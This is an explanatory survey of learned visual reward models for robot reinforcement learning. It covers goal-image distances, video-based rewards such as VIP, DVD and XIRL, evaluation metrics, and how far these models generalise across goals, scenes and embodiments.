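# Can one learned visual reward model score many goals? Generalisation across goal images and goal types in reinforcement learning

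## What a visual reward model is and what it means for one to generalise

A visual reward model is a learned function that takes camera images and a goal and returns a number for how close an agent, usually a robot, is to that goal. Researchers build these models for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a score that someone has to supply. If one model could score goals absent from its training data, whether they came as a photograph, a video or a sentence, nobody would have to write a new scoring rule for each task. Researchers disagree about how far this is possible, partly because "generalise" can refer to several different abilities.

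### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Suppose a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At each moment it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. The action changes the scene (the gripper moves, the drawer slides or sticks), and the robot receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number for how well the attempt is going. A recorded attempt is called a rollout. Training means running many rollouts and adjusting the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more likely.

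Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the only reward is a 1 at the moment the drawer opens. Opening it at step 2 is then worth 0.81 and opening it at step 10 about 0.35, so a faster policy wins. Drawers enter this formula only through $r_t$. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), accordingly, the reward signal is what defines the agent's goal.

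An engineer can write that reward by hand. For the middle drawer, it might be minus the distance from the gripper to the handle, plus a term for how far the drawer has come out, plus a bonus once it is open. A formula like this needs exact positions, which are often available only in simulation, according to Krack, Jülg and colleagues in *Rewarding DINO* (2026). Lee and colleagues say that people working with real robots typically either label rollouts one by one or tune brittle formulas through long trial and error.

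A reward formula written for opening one drawer has to be changed for other goals. For closing the drawer, the term for how far it has come out has to change sign. For opening the upper drawer, the formula needs another handle. For putting a mug in the drawer, it needs new terms for grasping, carrying and letting go. Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) argue in *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* that a person might put up with specifying a reward for the cuts and holes of one table, but would hardly do so for every type of furniture. The problem has become more pressing as policies have become more general. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that hand design adds work with every task such a policy takes on.

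### One function, many goals

The way out is to make the goal an input. Instead of one function for opening and a different one for closing, there is a single function

$$R(s, g)$$

where $s$ is the current image (or the last few images) and $g$ is the goal. A new goal then changes what goes into the function and leaves the function alone.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, offer a compact instance. Their goal is a goal image, a picture of the desired outcome, and their reward is

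$$r(s, g) = -\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert$$

Here $e$ is a network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with other such lists. Real embeddings are longer, but suppose this one had two numbers and the embedding of the open drawer picture was (3, 4). If the current image were at (0, 0), the reward would be −5. If it were at (3, 2), closer to the goal, the reward would be −2. To change the goal to a closed drawer, the user replaces the goal picture with one of a closed drawer.

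Instead of a distance, the number can be a progress score, an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 when the observation satisfies the goal. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses such a score and defines progress at frame $t$ of an expert's $T$-frame video as $t/T$, so frame 15 of 30 counts as half done whether or not the drawer has moved by then. Other models return a probability of success or a preference between two rollouts. Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods into five families by the question their output is used to answer.

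The goal $g$ can be a picture, a sentence, a sketch, a spoken command or a video of somebody doing the task. This form is called the goal type, and the choice matters, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026). Language is easy to supply but can leave out physical detail, such as how far to open a drawer. A goal image shows this, but somebody has to produce it, and it also fixes the lighting, the camera angle and the position of irrelevant objects such as a mug. A reward model that compares images has to determine which of these differences to ignore.

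Writing a reward model as $R(s, g)$ does not guarantee that it generalises across goals. A trained network returns a number for any image and any goal in a format it accepts, but only a test can show whether that number is meaningful for a goal outside the training data.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Suppose engineers have trained a reward model on rollouts in which one fixed camera films one robot arm opening the drawers of one white cabinet. Each rollout has a goal image. They could apply the model beyond that data in at least four ways.

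The mildest form of generalisation is to a new picture of a familiar goal. The picture might show the middle drawer open, as in training, but in evening light or with the cabinet shifted a few centimetres. For a goal in words, the equivalent is a paraphrase, such as "pull out the middle drawer" instead of "open the middle drawer". In both cases, the model has to treat two different inputs as the same request.

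Generalising to a new task, object or scene is harder. The robot might now have to close the drawer, or open a wooden drawer with a different handle in somebody's kitchen. No training example showed the outcome that should get a high score, so the model has to infer it from the goal.

A new robot or camera can make the images unfamiliar even when the outcome is familiar. An open drawer is the same result whether a metal gripper or a human hand pulled it, and whether the camera is on a tripod or on the robot's wrist. Researchers call the physical form of the agent its embodiment. They are interested in this kind of transfer in large part because videos of people are far more plentiful than videos of robots.

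A new goal type changes $g$ itself. The user types a sentence or draws a sketch instead of providing a photograph of the open drawer. A model that compares two photographs may be unable to accept a sentence as input. Edwards and colleagues used a reward function that stays fixed across different goals, but they still had to train a new one for each goal type.

Not all surveys divide the subject this way. Zhang and colleagues separate tests of new tasks, new viewpoints and scenes, and new embodiments, but they treat the goal type as part of a model's interface and have no category for tests that change it. This can make comparisons harder to interpret. For example, *Robometer* (2026) compares the reward model it introduces, also called Robometer, with RoboDopamine, which was designed to receive a goal image along with the instruction. The experiments left out the image so that all the models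 were tested under the same conditions. That choice was reasonable, but it means RoboDopamine's score reflects a change of goal type as well as unfamiliar tasks.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the next. Krack and colleagues trained a small reward model on 24 simulated tasks, with goals in words, and measured how often it put two moments of the same task in the right order. When they reworded the goals, this accuracy fell by 0.002. But accuracy was 0.93 for opening a drawer, which was in the training data, and 0.51, about chance, for closing one, which was not. Part of this drop comes from the test. The simulator's own reward for closing is nearly all-or-nothing and stays at zero through most random motion, so there is little true order to recover. The model did better on rollouts by an expert policy, but its errors there could still mislead a learner. In one expert rollout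 of an unfamiliar closing task, the predicted reward started high, fell as the arm moved away, and peaked only when the arm closed the drawer.

Such gaps arise partly because learned rewards rely on spurious correlations in their training data, a problem that *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) aims to fix. If the gripper is always next to the handle when a drawer is open, a model can score well by tracking the gripper and ignoring the drawer. A request to close the drawer will expose this error, but new photographs of the same outcome will not, because the gripper is next to the handle in those as well.

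### A reward model that generalises is not a policy that generalises

The reward model, which gives scores, and the policy, which chooses actions, are usually separate networks. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, freezes the reward model and trains only the policy. Both networks can take the goal as an input, as in the method of Nair and colleagues, and either can generalise to a new goal when the other cannot.

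When a robot tries to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen cabinet, either the policy or the reward model may fail to generalise. If only the reward model generalises, the arm fumbles and the score is correctly low, but more training against the same reward can teach the policy to open the new drawer. It is worse if only the policy generalises, because the robot then gets a low score even when it opens the drawer on the first try, and further training can push the policy away from what it already does well.

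This also makes a policy's success an unreliable measure of how good its reward is. Zhang and colleagues note that the outcome also depends on how the robot explores, the policy's design, how engineers reset the scene between attempts, and the physics of the environment. A policy can improve even when its reward tracks progress badly, and a progress score can be accurate but too sparse, noisy or slow to train on.

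### Four measures of a reward model

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's score and the true one. Lee and colleagues use it with grades from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). If three rollouts deserve 5, 2 and 1 and the model gives them 4, 2 and 3, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, and the error is 1.0. A lower error is better, but the average doesn't show whether the model makes frequent small errors or rare large ones. A model that is always one grade off has the same error as one that is right three times out of four and then gives a complete failure full marks.

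Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that the rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If rollout A is truly better than B, and B better than C, but the model ranks them A, C, B, then two pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and without ties a tau of 0.5 means that three pairs in four agree. On expert rollouts, Krack and colleagues report a tau of 0.94 for opening the drawer and 0.72 for closing it, a much smaller drop than in accuracy over all their data. They rank moments within a rollout. Liang and colleagues use tau for a different test, in which they rank whole rollouts by their final scores.

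Value-order correlation measures whether scores rise with time in a video of a successful attempt. Ma and colleagues, who introduced it, compute the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. For example, four frames that score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 have one neighbouring pair out of order, which gives 0.8 out of a possible 1 with Spearman's formula, a standard rank correlation. The measure needs no human labels, but a model can do well on it without using the video. Liang and colleagues tested a "model" that reported only the fraction of time elapsed. It got 1.000, higher than any real model in their study, but a tau of zero, because it gave every rollout the same final score.

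AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The result depends on which failures are included. On a drawer-opening robot, Luo and colleagues found that the Robometer model had an AUROC of 0.850 against all failures but only 0.539 against rollouts that opened the wrong drawer.

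### Five views and four questions

Researchers hold roughly five views on how much of this a single model can do. Some think distance to a goal image is enough if the embedding is good. Others think a demonstration video should define the goal, since a video also shows how the task unfolds. A third group expects general vision-language models, which are large models trained on images or video together with text, to score any goal that a person can put into words. A fourth thinks one model can score many goals only after training on robot successes and failures. The sceptics think each task needs its own reward model. These groups disagree on four questions: whether one model can serve several types of goal, how accurately it scores goals it never trained on, what errors it makes, and whether its scores stay reliable once a policy trains on them.

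## The view that distance to a goal image is enough

A photograph of an open drawer specifies most of what a robot should achieve. If a network could embed camera images so that those nearer to success always lay nearer to the photograph's embedding, the reward for any goal would be the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image, and each new goal would need only one picture. Researchers have pursued this idea since 2016, and much of their work concerns what the distance should measure.

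### One formula, many pictures

Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, wanted a reward function that stays the same across tasks. Their formula is

$$F(T_A, T_G) = \frac{1}{e^{D(T_A, T_G)}}$$

where $T_A$ is a picture of the agent's current state, $T_G$ is a picture of the goal and $D$ is the distance between them. The reward is 1 when the pictures match, about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.05 at a distance of 3.

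Nothing in $D$ is learned. The program crops both pictures, scales them to the same size and computes their HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients), which count the edges running in each direction within each cell of a picture. $D$ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of counts. HOG features don't capture colour or texture, so the two pictures can come from rather different sources.

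Two of the three tests were video games. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, the goal picture was a black screen. An agent trained on the picture-based reward reached a nearly optimal score. It beat an agent that earned one point per brick, although that second agent had started well and then declined, probably because its learning rate was badly tuned. In Flappy Bird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes, the goal picture was a screenshot edited to place the bird in a gap. The picture-based reward again led to a higher score than the hand-written one.

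The third test used the simulated face of the robot Kobian, which had to look happy or surprised. Each picture summarised movement over several frames, and in one version the goal came from videos of human faces. The robot learned to stretch its mouth sideways for happiness and to raise its eyebrows for surprise, though training on the human happy face never settled on one behaviour.

Edwards and colleagues note that an agent in the games collects this reward at every step while it stays alive, so it would learn to survive even with a poor similarity measure. They checked which screens scored highest and lowest during play, and the ranking looked sensible. The reward varied somewhat between tasks, because they adjusted the cell size each time and chose by hand whether to compare the whole screen, a window of it or a summary of movement. Game screens are also far simpler than camera images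 of a kitchen.

### Why pixels fail and what replaces them

An even simpler reward would subtract the current image from the goal image pixel by pixel. Suppose a robot has to push a dark puck 30 cm across a white table. The images differ in two patches, one where the puck is and one where it should be. After a push of 10 cm, they still differ in two patches of the same size, so the distance has not changed. It starts to fall only when the puck overlaps its target, so the robot gets no guidance for most of the way. A cloud passing the window changes every pixel, which can change the distance even when the puck has not moved.

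Nair and colleagues therefore measure distance in an embedding, with the reward described in the previous section. Their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), gets the embedding from a variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the image from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt image and also penalises lists that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Because of the second penalty, a list drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes into a plausible scene.

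RIG uses this to let the robot set its own goals. The robot first moves at random and collects images (10,000 for most of the simulated tasks), and the autoencoder trains on them. The algorithm then draws a random list of numbers to use as a goal embedding, and the policy tries to reach that goal. Afterwards, the algorithm swaps other goals into the stored experience and recomputes the rewards, so the policy can learn about many goals from a single push. A person supplies a real goal image only after training.

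In simulated pushing, the policy learned faster when the reward was based on distance in the embedding rather than distance in pixels. On a real robot arm, the puck ended up 4.5 cm from its target on average over 15 rollouts, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline with a pixel-distance reward. The baseline's policy also took raw pixels as input, so the difference in reward may not explain the whole gap.

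All of this happened in one scene with the same puck. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) changed the colour of a simulated puck from rollout to rollout, and RIG never improved on its initial random behaviour. This was partly because it generated impossible goals for itself, such as moving a red puck when only a blue one was on the table. Their revised method encodes the first image of each rollout separately, as context, and passes only what changes during the rollout through a narrow channel. The goal and the current image share that context, so it cancels out of the distance between them, which then depends mostly on the object's position.

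With this change, the simulated policy performed almost as well as one with access to the true positions. A real robot then practised pushing 20 objects, starting from about three hours of recorded interaction. The objects ended a median of 14.0 cm from the goal, compared with 17.1 cm for RIG. For objects absent from training, the median was 11.5 cm. Each figure comes from only ten rollouts, too few to conclude that new objects are easier. The result does suggest that the reward did not require training on the particular object, although the goal image still showed that object in the same bin.

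### VIP: a distance learned from videos of people

The most ambitious form of this view learns the distance without any robot images. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, which trains a network on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday things. The network then scores robot tasks without further training.

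VIP treats the last frame of any clip as the goal of the person wearing the camera. The algorithm cuts a random clip out of a video and takes its first frame $o_0$, its last frame $g$, and two neighbouring frames $o$ and $o'$ from in between. Each frame before the goal has a reward of −1, and the goal frame has a reward of 0. A frame's value is the discounted sum of the rewards from that frame onward, which equals minus the discounted number of steps left. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a frame three steps before the goal has the value −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or −2.71.

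Reinforcement learning normally needs to know which actions led from one frame to the next, and a video of somebody's hands does not come with motor commands. Ma and colleagues get around this with a mathematical rewriting. The original problem is to find the best policy that stays close to the behaviour in the videos. Its dual, an equivalent problem under their assumptions, is to find a value function, and actions do not appear in it. They then do without a separate value network and simply define the value as minus the distance between embeddings:

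$$V(o; g) = -\lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

Here $\phi$ is the network that produces the embeddings. If $d(o)$ stands for the distance from frame $o$ to the goal, training minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_0)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(1 + \gamma\, d(o') - d(o)\big)\big]$$

for frames $o$ that are not themselves the goal. (The final formula printed in the paper has the opposite signs on $d(o)$ and $d(o')$. That looks like a slip, since the derivation leading up to it gives the signs used here.)

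The first term pulls the start of the clip towards its end. The second is large whenever a frame is less than one step farther from the goal than the next frame, so it pushes earlier frames farther from the goal, in order. In the ideal case, each frame's distance is 1 plus $\gamma$ times the next frame's distance, which is again the discounted number of steps left. The embedding distance therefore estimates time, and two frames that look different can still be close in the embedding if one usually follows soon after the other.

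To use VIP as a reward, the researchers freeze the network and pay the robot for the change in distance:

$$R(o_t, o_{t+1}; g) = d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1})$$

Suppose the goal image shows an open drawer and three successive frames lie at distances 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 from it. The robot gets +0.3 for the first step. On the second step the gripper slips, the drawer slides back a little, and the reward is −0.1. The total is +0.2, which is the first distance minus the last. The intermediate distances cancel, so apart from a small effect of discounting, the robot cannot build up reward by pulling the drawer out and pushing it in again.

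The researchers tested VIP in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each filmed from three camera positions. They used a planner that tries out many sequences of actions in the simulator and favours those with the best score. With VIP's reward, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% with a larger search budget. The baselines were R3M (trained on the same videos along with text descriptions of them), two networks trained on ordinary photographs, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. With the baselines' rewards, more search often made the results worse, because the planner found images that scored well even though the task was not done.

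VIP's advantage seems to come from the distances it learns, not from better image features in general. When used only as encoders for imitation learning, VIP reached 53.6% success and R3M 55.9%.

The experiments on a real robot arm used about 20 demonstrations for each task, except the drawer task, which used 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. They compared plain imitation with a version that gave more weight to steps that earned more reward. Each figure in the table is the success rate over ten trials.

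| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Ten trials is not many, but the pattern is consistent, and VIP's reward clearly identifies useful moments in the demonstrations. A version of VIP trained only on the robot's own demonstrations failed in every trial, so the human videos were essential. The table does not test exploration, because the robot only reweighted recorded data. In simulation, a policy that learned by trial and error from VIP's reward reached 40% success, while one rewarded only for completing the task learned nothing.

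VIP's distance to the goal image also does not fall steadily. In the robot demonstrations, it rose at 24% of steps, compared with 32% for R3M and 44% for CLIP. VIP would therefore give a negative reward at about a quarter of the steps, even though each video shows a robot completing its task.

### When the arm counts for more than the object

A distance between whole images depends on everything in them. If the goal image shows the drawer open and the arm happens to be resting on the left, the robot can reduce much of the distance by resting its arm on the left, without opening the drawer.

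Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues found this in simulated puck pushing in *ROLL* (2020). They tested Skew-Fit, an earlier method from the same family as RIG, on goal images in which both the arm and the puck had moved. In tasks with hurdles on the table, Skew-Fit's policy lined up the arm with the goal image and often ignored the puck.

They remove the arm and the background from the image before measuring distance. The robot first moves its arm around in an empty scene, so that a program can learn the background and a network can learn what the robot looks like. They then treat any pixels that are neither background nor robot as the object, and put only those into the embedding. This fails when the arm hides the puck, so the researchers add a network with memory, trained to infer the object's position from earlier frames. With 85% of the puck's pixels removed, this network's estimate of the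 position was off by about 1 cm, compared with 3.1 cm without memory.

Distance in this object-only embedding followed the true distance to the goal much more closely than distance in the whole-image version did. The policies learned faster and ended nearer the goal in four of five simulated tasks, and did about equally well in the fifth, opening a door. This answers the objection well, but the method needs a static background, which rules out a camera on the robot's wrist. It also assumes that the arm's position is never part of the goal.

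*General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drops the picture of the outcome. The goal is a mask, a black-and-white image in which the white pixels mark the target object in the current camera view. The mask has no colour or texture, so a banana and an apple differ as goals only in outline. The policy also receives the ordinary camera image, which does show colours and textures. In simulation, arms trained on 15 objects reached the target in 99.9% of trials, and did just as well on five objects kept out of training. Agents given a close-up photograph of the target as their goal learned poorly.

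The 99.9% is a result about policies more than about rewards. The simulator supplied perfect masks, and the reward in that experiment was the true distance to the object. In a separate experiment the reward came from the mask itself:

$$R^{mask} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1$$

where $R'$ is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The camera sits near the gripper, so the object fills more of the view as the arm approaches. A mask covering 5% of the image gives a reward of about 0.24, and one covering 20% gives about 0.76. Arms trained on this reward learned to reach about as well as those trained on true distance.

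But the size of a mask only measures how close the camera is to the object, so it can't be used to tell an open drawer from a closed one. When Shahriar and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick things up, they based the reward for lifting on the object's height, not on the image.

A real robot has to get its masks from an object detector. An arm learned to reach four objects in 60,000 steps with the detector Detic, but failed with Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO kept marking objects that were not there, and the policy was optimising for the reward from those false masks.

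Lin, Baweja and Held warned about this kind of failure in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019). They argue that a learned embedding is not guaranteed to be suitable for computing rewards, and that an agent can exploit the regions where it is wrong. They also flipped rewards at random in a simple reaching task to measure which errors matter most. The agent still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply when failures sometimes earned a reward. A false reward gives the agent a reason to return to the wrong place.

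Lin and colleagues instead keep the goal image but drop the distance. The agent gets a positive reward only if its observation matches the goal image exactly. This never happens with a real camera, so for 45% of the training samples the algorithm replaces the goal in a stored attempt with the image the robot actually reached, which makes the match exact. They show that the agent's value function then ranks actions by how many steps remain to the goal, which is much the same quantity that VIP is meant to estimate from human videos. But here each agent has to learn it from its own experience, so the method is more useful for training a policy in one environment than for building a reward model that carries over to the next robot.

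### Detours

Sometimes a robot has to move away from the goal to reach it. If a mug stands in front of the drawer, the arm must first move the mug, and meanwhile the image may look less like the goal. In the example above, the step from 0.6 to 0.7 could have been a slip or a necessary detour, and the reward would be −0.1 either way.

Because the intermediate distances cancel, a detour that ends at the goal earns the same total reward as a direct route, so an algorithm that considers whole rollouts has little reason to avoid it. A planner that looks only a short way ahead is more likely to reject the detour. The planner in the VIP experiments looks 12 steps ahead and in effect scores each sequence by its final distance, so a detour that takes more than 12 steps appears only to increase the distance to the goal.

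A better reply is that the distance should measure time rather than appearance. In a video of somebody who moves the mug and then opens the drawer, the time left until the drawer is open falls even while the hand is moving the mug. An embedding trained on time could therefore learn to count moving the mug as progress. The older autoencoder embeddings have no such training. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025), which uses them in a method for learning goals from images, lists among its limitations that straight-line distance often fails to reflect the true layout of an environment and can mislead the agent.

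*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether learned distances account for obstacles, using a U-shaped maze where heading straight for the goal often means running into a wall. Distances from the new method had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the length of the shortest route, against 0.47 for an older method called CRL. For pairs of positions where the direct line and the shortest route lead in different directions, moving to reduce the learned distance gave a correct first move 70.9% of the time with the new method and 64.7% with CRL. That gap could be chance, because each average comes from five training runs and CRL's results varied by about ten points. With both methods, the first move was wrong in more than a quarter of these harder cases, even though the maze has only one bend.

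Researchers in robot navigation have also been somewhat cautious about this view. *VLD* (2025) describes a network that takes recent camera images and a goal image and predicts how far away the goal is in time. But the reward used to train the navigation policy is based on the simulator's true geometric distance, not the network's prediction.

VIP has a related weakness that training on time does not remove. Its distance from $o$ to $g$ always equals its distance from $g$ to $o$. Getting spilled water back into a glass takes much longer than spilling it, but a symmetric distance assigns both the same value. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, say that they did not see it affect their results, and suggest one-way distances as a next step.

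### A goal photographed somewhere else

If the photograph of the open drawer comes from a different kitchen, differences in the wall, the handle and the camera angle add to the distance, and the robot can do nothing about them. Rewarding changes in straight-line distance does not remove this effect, because the distance they add does not cancel when one distance is subtracted from another.

Suppose the robot can reduce the part of the distance it controls from 0.9 to 0 by opening the drawer. With a matching photograph, its total reward is 0.9. If the photograph comes from a different kitchen and this adds an offset of 3 at right angles to that part, the distance starts at $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.9^2}$, or about 3.13, and ends at 3, so the total reward is only about 0.13. Random changes in the distance that were harmless before could easily be larger than that.

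The usual answer is to take the goal image in the robot's own workspace. The RIG and VIP experiments both did this. On the real robot, VIP's goal was the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames, which came from the same camera over the same table. Ma and colleagues say they tested only goal images from the same domain. Their results therefore show that the reward model generalises to unfamiliar robots and tasks, but give no evidence that it can handle goal images from other domains.

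*GoalLadder* (2025) finds a suitable goal image automatically. A vision-language model rates images that the agent has come across during training, and the best-rated one becomes the goal image. The reward is the negative distance to that image in an embedding learned from the agent's own observations. The goal image is unlikely to be out of place, because it shows a state the agent has already reached. But what counts as success now depends on the vision-language model's ratings rather than on the distance.

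Another reply is to remove the scene from the comparison, which HOG features, the contextual autoencoder and the object-only embedding all do to some degree. XIRL, which learns from demonstration videos, aims to remove differences between bodies. None of the experiments with these image-goal methods used a photograph of one room as the goal for a robot in another. A photograph also cannot show some goals, such as following steps in a given order. LIV, a successor to VIP, accepts goals as sentences as well as images.

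### Predicting seconds

When the distance stands for time, a model can predict it directly instead of comparing two images. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. They use more than 7,000 hours of video from real robots, simulations and people wearing cameras.

Labelling takes almost no effort. If $t_G$ is the moment of completion, a frame at time $t$ gets the label $\max(0, t_G - t)$, so in a clip that reaches its goal after 20 seconds, the frame at 5 seconds has the label 15. The main work was making the model use the images. It receives eight frames at once, and if these are evenly spaced and in order, it can produce a plausible countdown without using their content. Huang and colleagues therefore pick frames at irregular times, present many of them out of order, and block each prediction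 from drawing on the others during training. The shuffling mattered most.

As a reward, the model works much like VIP. The potential is the negative of the predicted time remaining, and the reward is the change in potential, so going from 12 seconds left to 9 earns the robot 3, before discounting. Unlike an embedding distance, the predicted time does not have to be symmetric. It can also rise again when things go wrong. In one recorded attempt, the robot moved away from a useful position and the potential dropped sharply, while Robometer's progress score barely changed. One weakness is that the labels are based on elapsed time, so a pause in the middle of a demonstration counts as progress.

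RynnValue had an average Kendall's tau of 0.704 on unfamiliar robot data, which supports the idea that time to completion is a good quantity to predict across many tasks. But its goal is an instruction in words and it has no input for a goal image, so this result provides no evidence that an image is enough to specify those tasks.

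## The view that a demonstration video should define the goal

A goal image doesn't show the order of the steps or how the movement should be made, and for some tasks it isn't enough to tell success from failure. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, mention the task of moving two objects apart. A picture of two cups 20 cm apart shows a success if the cups started side by side and a failure if they started 40 cm apart. A demonstration video removes this ambiguity because it also shows where the cups started.

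Videos of people are also plentiful. Something-Something V2, a public collection, has 220,837 clips of people performing 174 kinds of basic action, such as closing something or pushing something from left to right. Recording that much variety with robots would be slow and expensive. But a human hand in a kitchen looks very different from a robot gripper in a laboratory, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle that difference.

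### DVD: a classifier for pairs of videos

Chen and colleagues' reward model, the domain-agnostic video discriminator (DVD), scores whether two videos show the same task, on a scale from 0 to 1. At test time, one video is a person's demonstration, which serves as the goal, and the other is the robot's attempt.

Training uses three videos at a time. Two of them, $d$ and $d'$, have the same task label, and the third, $d''$, has a different one. The model learns to maximise

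$$\log R(d, d') + \log\big(1 - R(d, d'')\big)$$

A frozen encoder turns each video into an embedding, and training changes only a small network that compares embeddings. If the network gives 0.9 to a matching pair and 0.2 to a non-matching pair, the total log-likelihood is about −0.33, and perfect scores would bring it to 0. About half the sampled videos come from robots, so a matching pair often consists of one robot video and one human video that have only the task in common.

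The robot in these experiments uses DVD to plan, not to train a policy. A separate network predicts the video that would follow from a sequence of actions. The robot samples 100 sequences, DVD compares each predicted video with the demonstration, and the robot carries out one of the five sequences whose videos match best.

The robot data were 120 demonstrations of each of three tasks in a simulated scene with a drawer, a faucet and a coffee cup. The human data came from up to 15 categories of Something-Something V2, with 853 to 3,170 clips in each. Chen and colleagues first tested familiar tasks in new scenes, changing the colours, then also the camera angle, then also the arrangement of objects. Adding human videos raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average. The prediction network had been trained in each new scene, so the comparison mainly tests the reward model.

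For the test on new tasks, the robot demonstrations showed opening the drawer, moving something from right to left, and leaving everything where it was. The table gives success rates on three other tasks in the original scene, averaged over three sets of 100 trials.

| Training videos | Close drawer | Turn faucet right | Push cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20.0% | 9.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
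| Robot only | 67.3% | 1.0% | 29.7% | 32.7% |
| Robot and 3 human categories | 66.3% | 19.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Robot and 6 human categories | 59.0% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Robot and 9 human categories | 57.7% | 52.7% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| Robot and 12 human categories | 31.7% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 46.0% |

With robot videos alone, the arm seems to have moved to the same area whatever the demonstration showed, and this movement happened to close the drawer. Human videos helped the model tell the tasks apart, but performance on the drawer task fell somewhat. Adding more categories did not always help, and the average fell by nine points when their number rose from nine to twelve.

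Results on a physical robot were similar. In an unfamiliar scene with a toy kitchen, the robot closed a door in 13 of 20 trials with six categories of human video and in 5 of 20 with robot videos alone. On an untrained task, pushing a tissue box to the left, it succeeded 14 times with the human videos and 6 times without them. Random actions succeeded 5 times on each task. With twelve human categories, successes dropped to 10 for the door and 9 for the tissue box.

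The test tasks were not entirely new to the model. Chen and colleagues kept the matching Something-Something V2 categories out of the comparison network's training, but the frozen encoder had been trained on the whole dataset and already had features for recognising those categories.

### XIRL: one task, many bodies

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on differences between bodies. To put five pens in a cup, a person might scoop them all up at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. The two videos differ in length and in almost every frame, but some moments correspond, such as when the last pen goes in.

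Their training method, temporal cycle-consistency, finds such moments without labels. For example, it might start at frame 10 of the gripper's video and find the frame of the person's video with the nearest embedding, say frame 4. It then finds the frame of the gripper's video whose embedding is nearest to that of frame 4. If this is frame 10 again, the loss is 0. If it is frame 13, the loss is $(13-10)^2 = 9$. (The real method uses weighted averages of frames so that the loss changes smoothly.) An embedding that describes progress through the task works much better for returning to the starting frame than one that mostly describes the gripper, because the person's video contains no gripper.

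The reward is then a distance to a goal embedding, much as in VIP:

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the trained encoder, $g$ is the average embedding of the last frames of all demonstrations, and $\kappa$ scales the result by the average distance at the start of a demonstration.

To test this, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a target zone. The agent can have one of four bodies (a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two arms), and there are 1,000 demonstrations for each. The long stick can sweep all three pieces at once, while the gripper often fetches them one by one and takes more than twice as long.

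The researchers trained the encoder on three bodies, used it to reward a policy that controlled the fourth, and repeated this for each body. XIRL's reward worked better than three other learned rewards. In some cases, the policy learned faster than one trained on the true fraction of debris swept, probably because the simulator gives that reward only at the end. In another test, an encoder trained on real videos of people rewarded a simulated robot arm for pushing an object. The arm learned faster than with the simulator's reward alone, and faster than with an earlier method that requires matching human and robot frames by hand. Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a physical robot.

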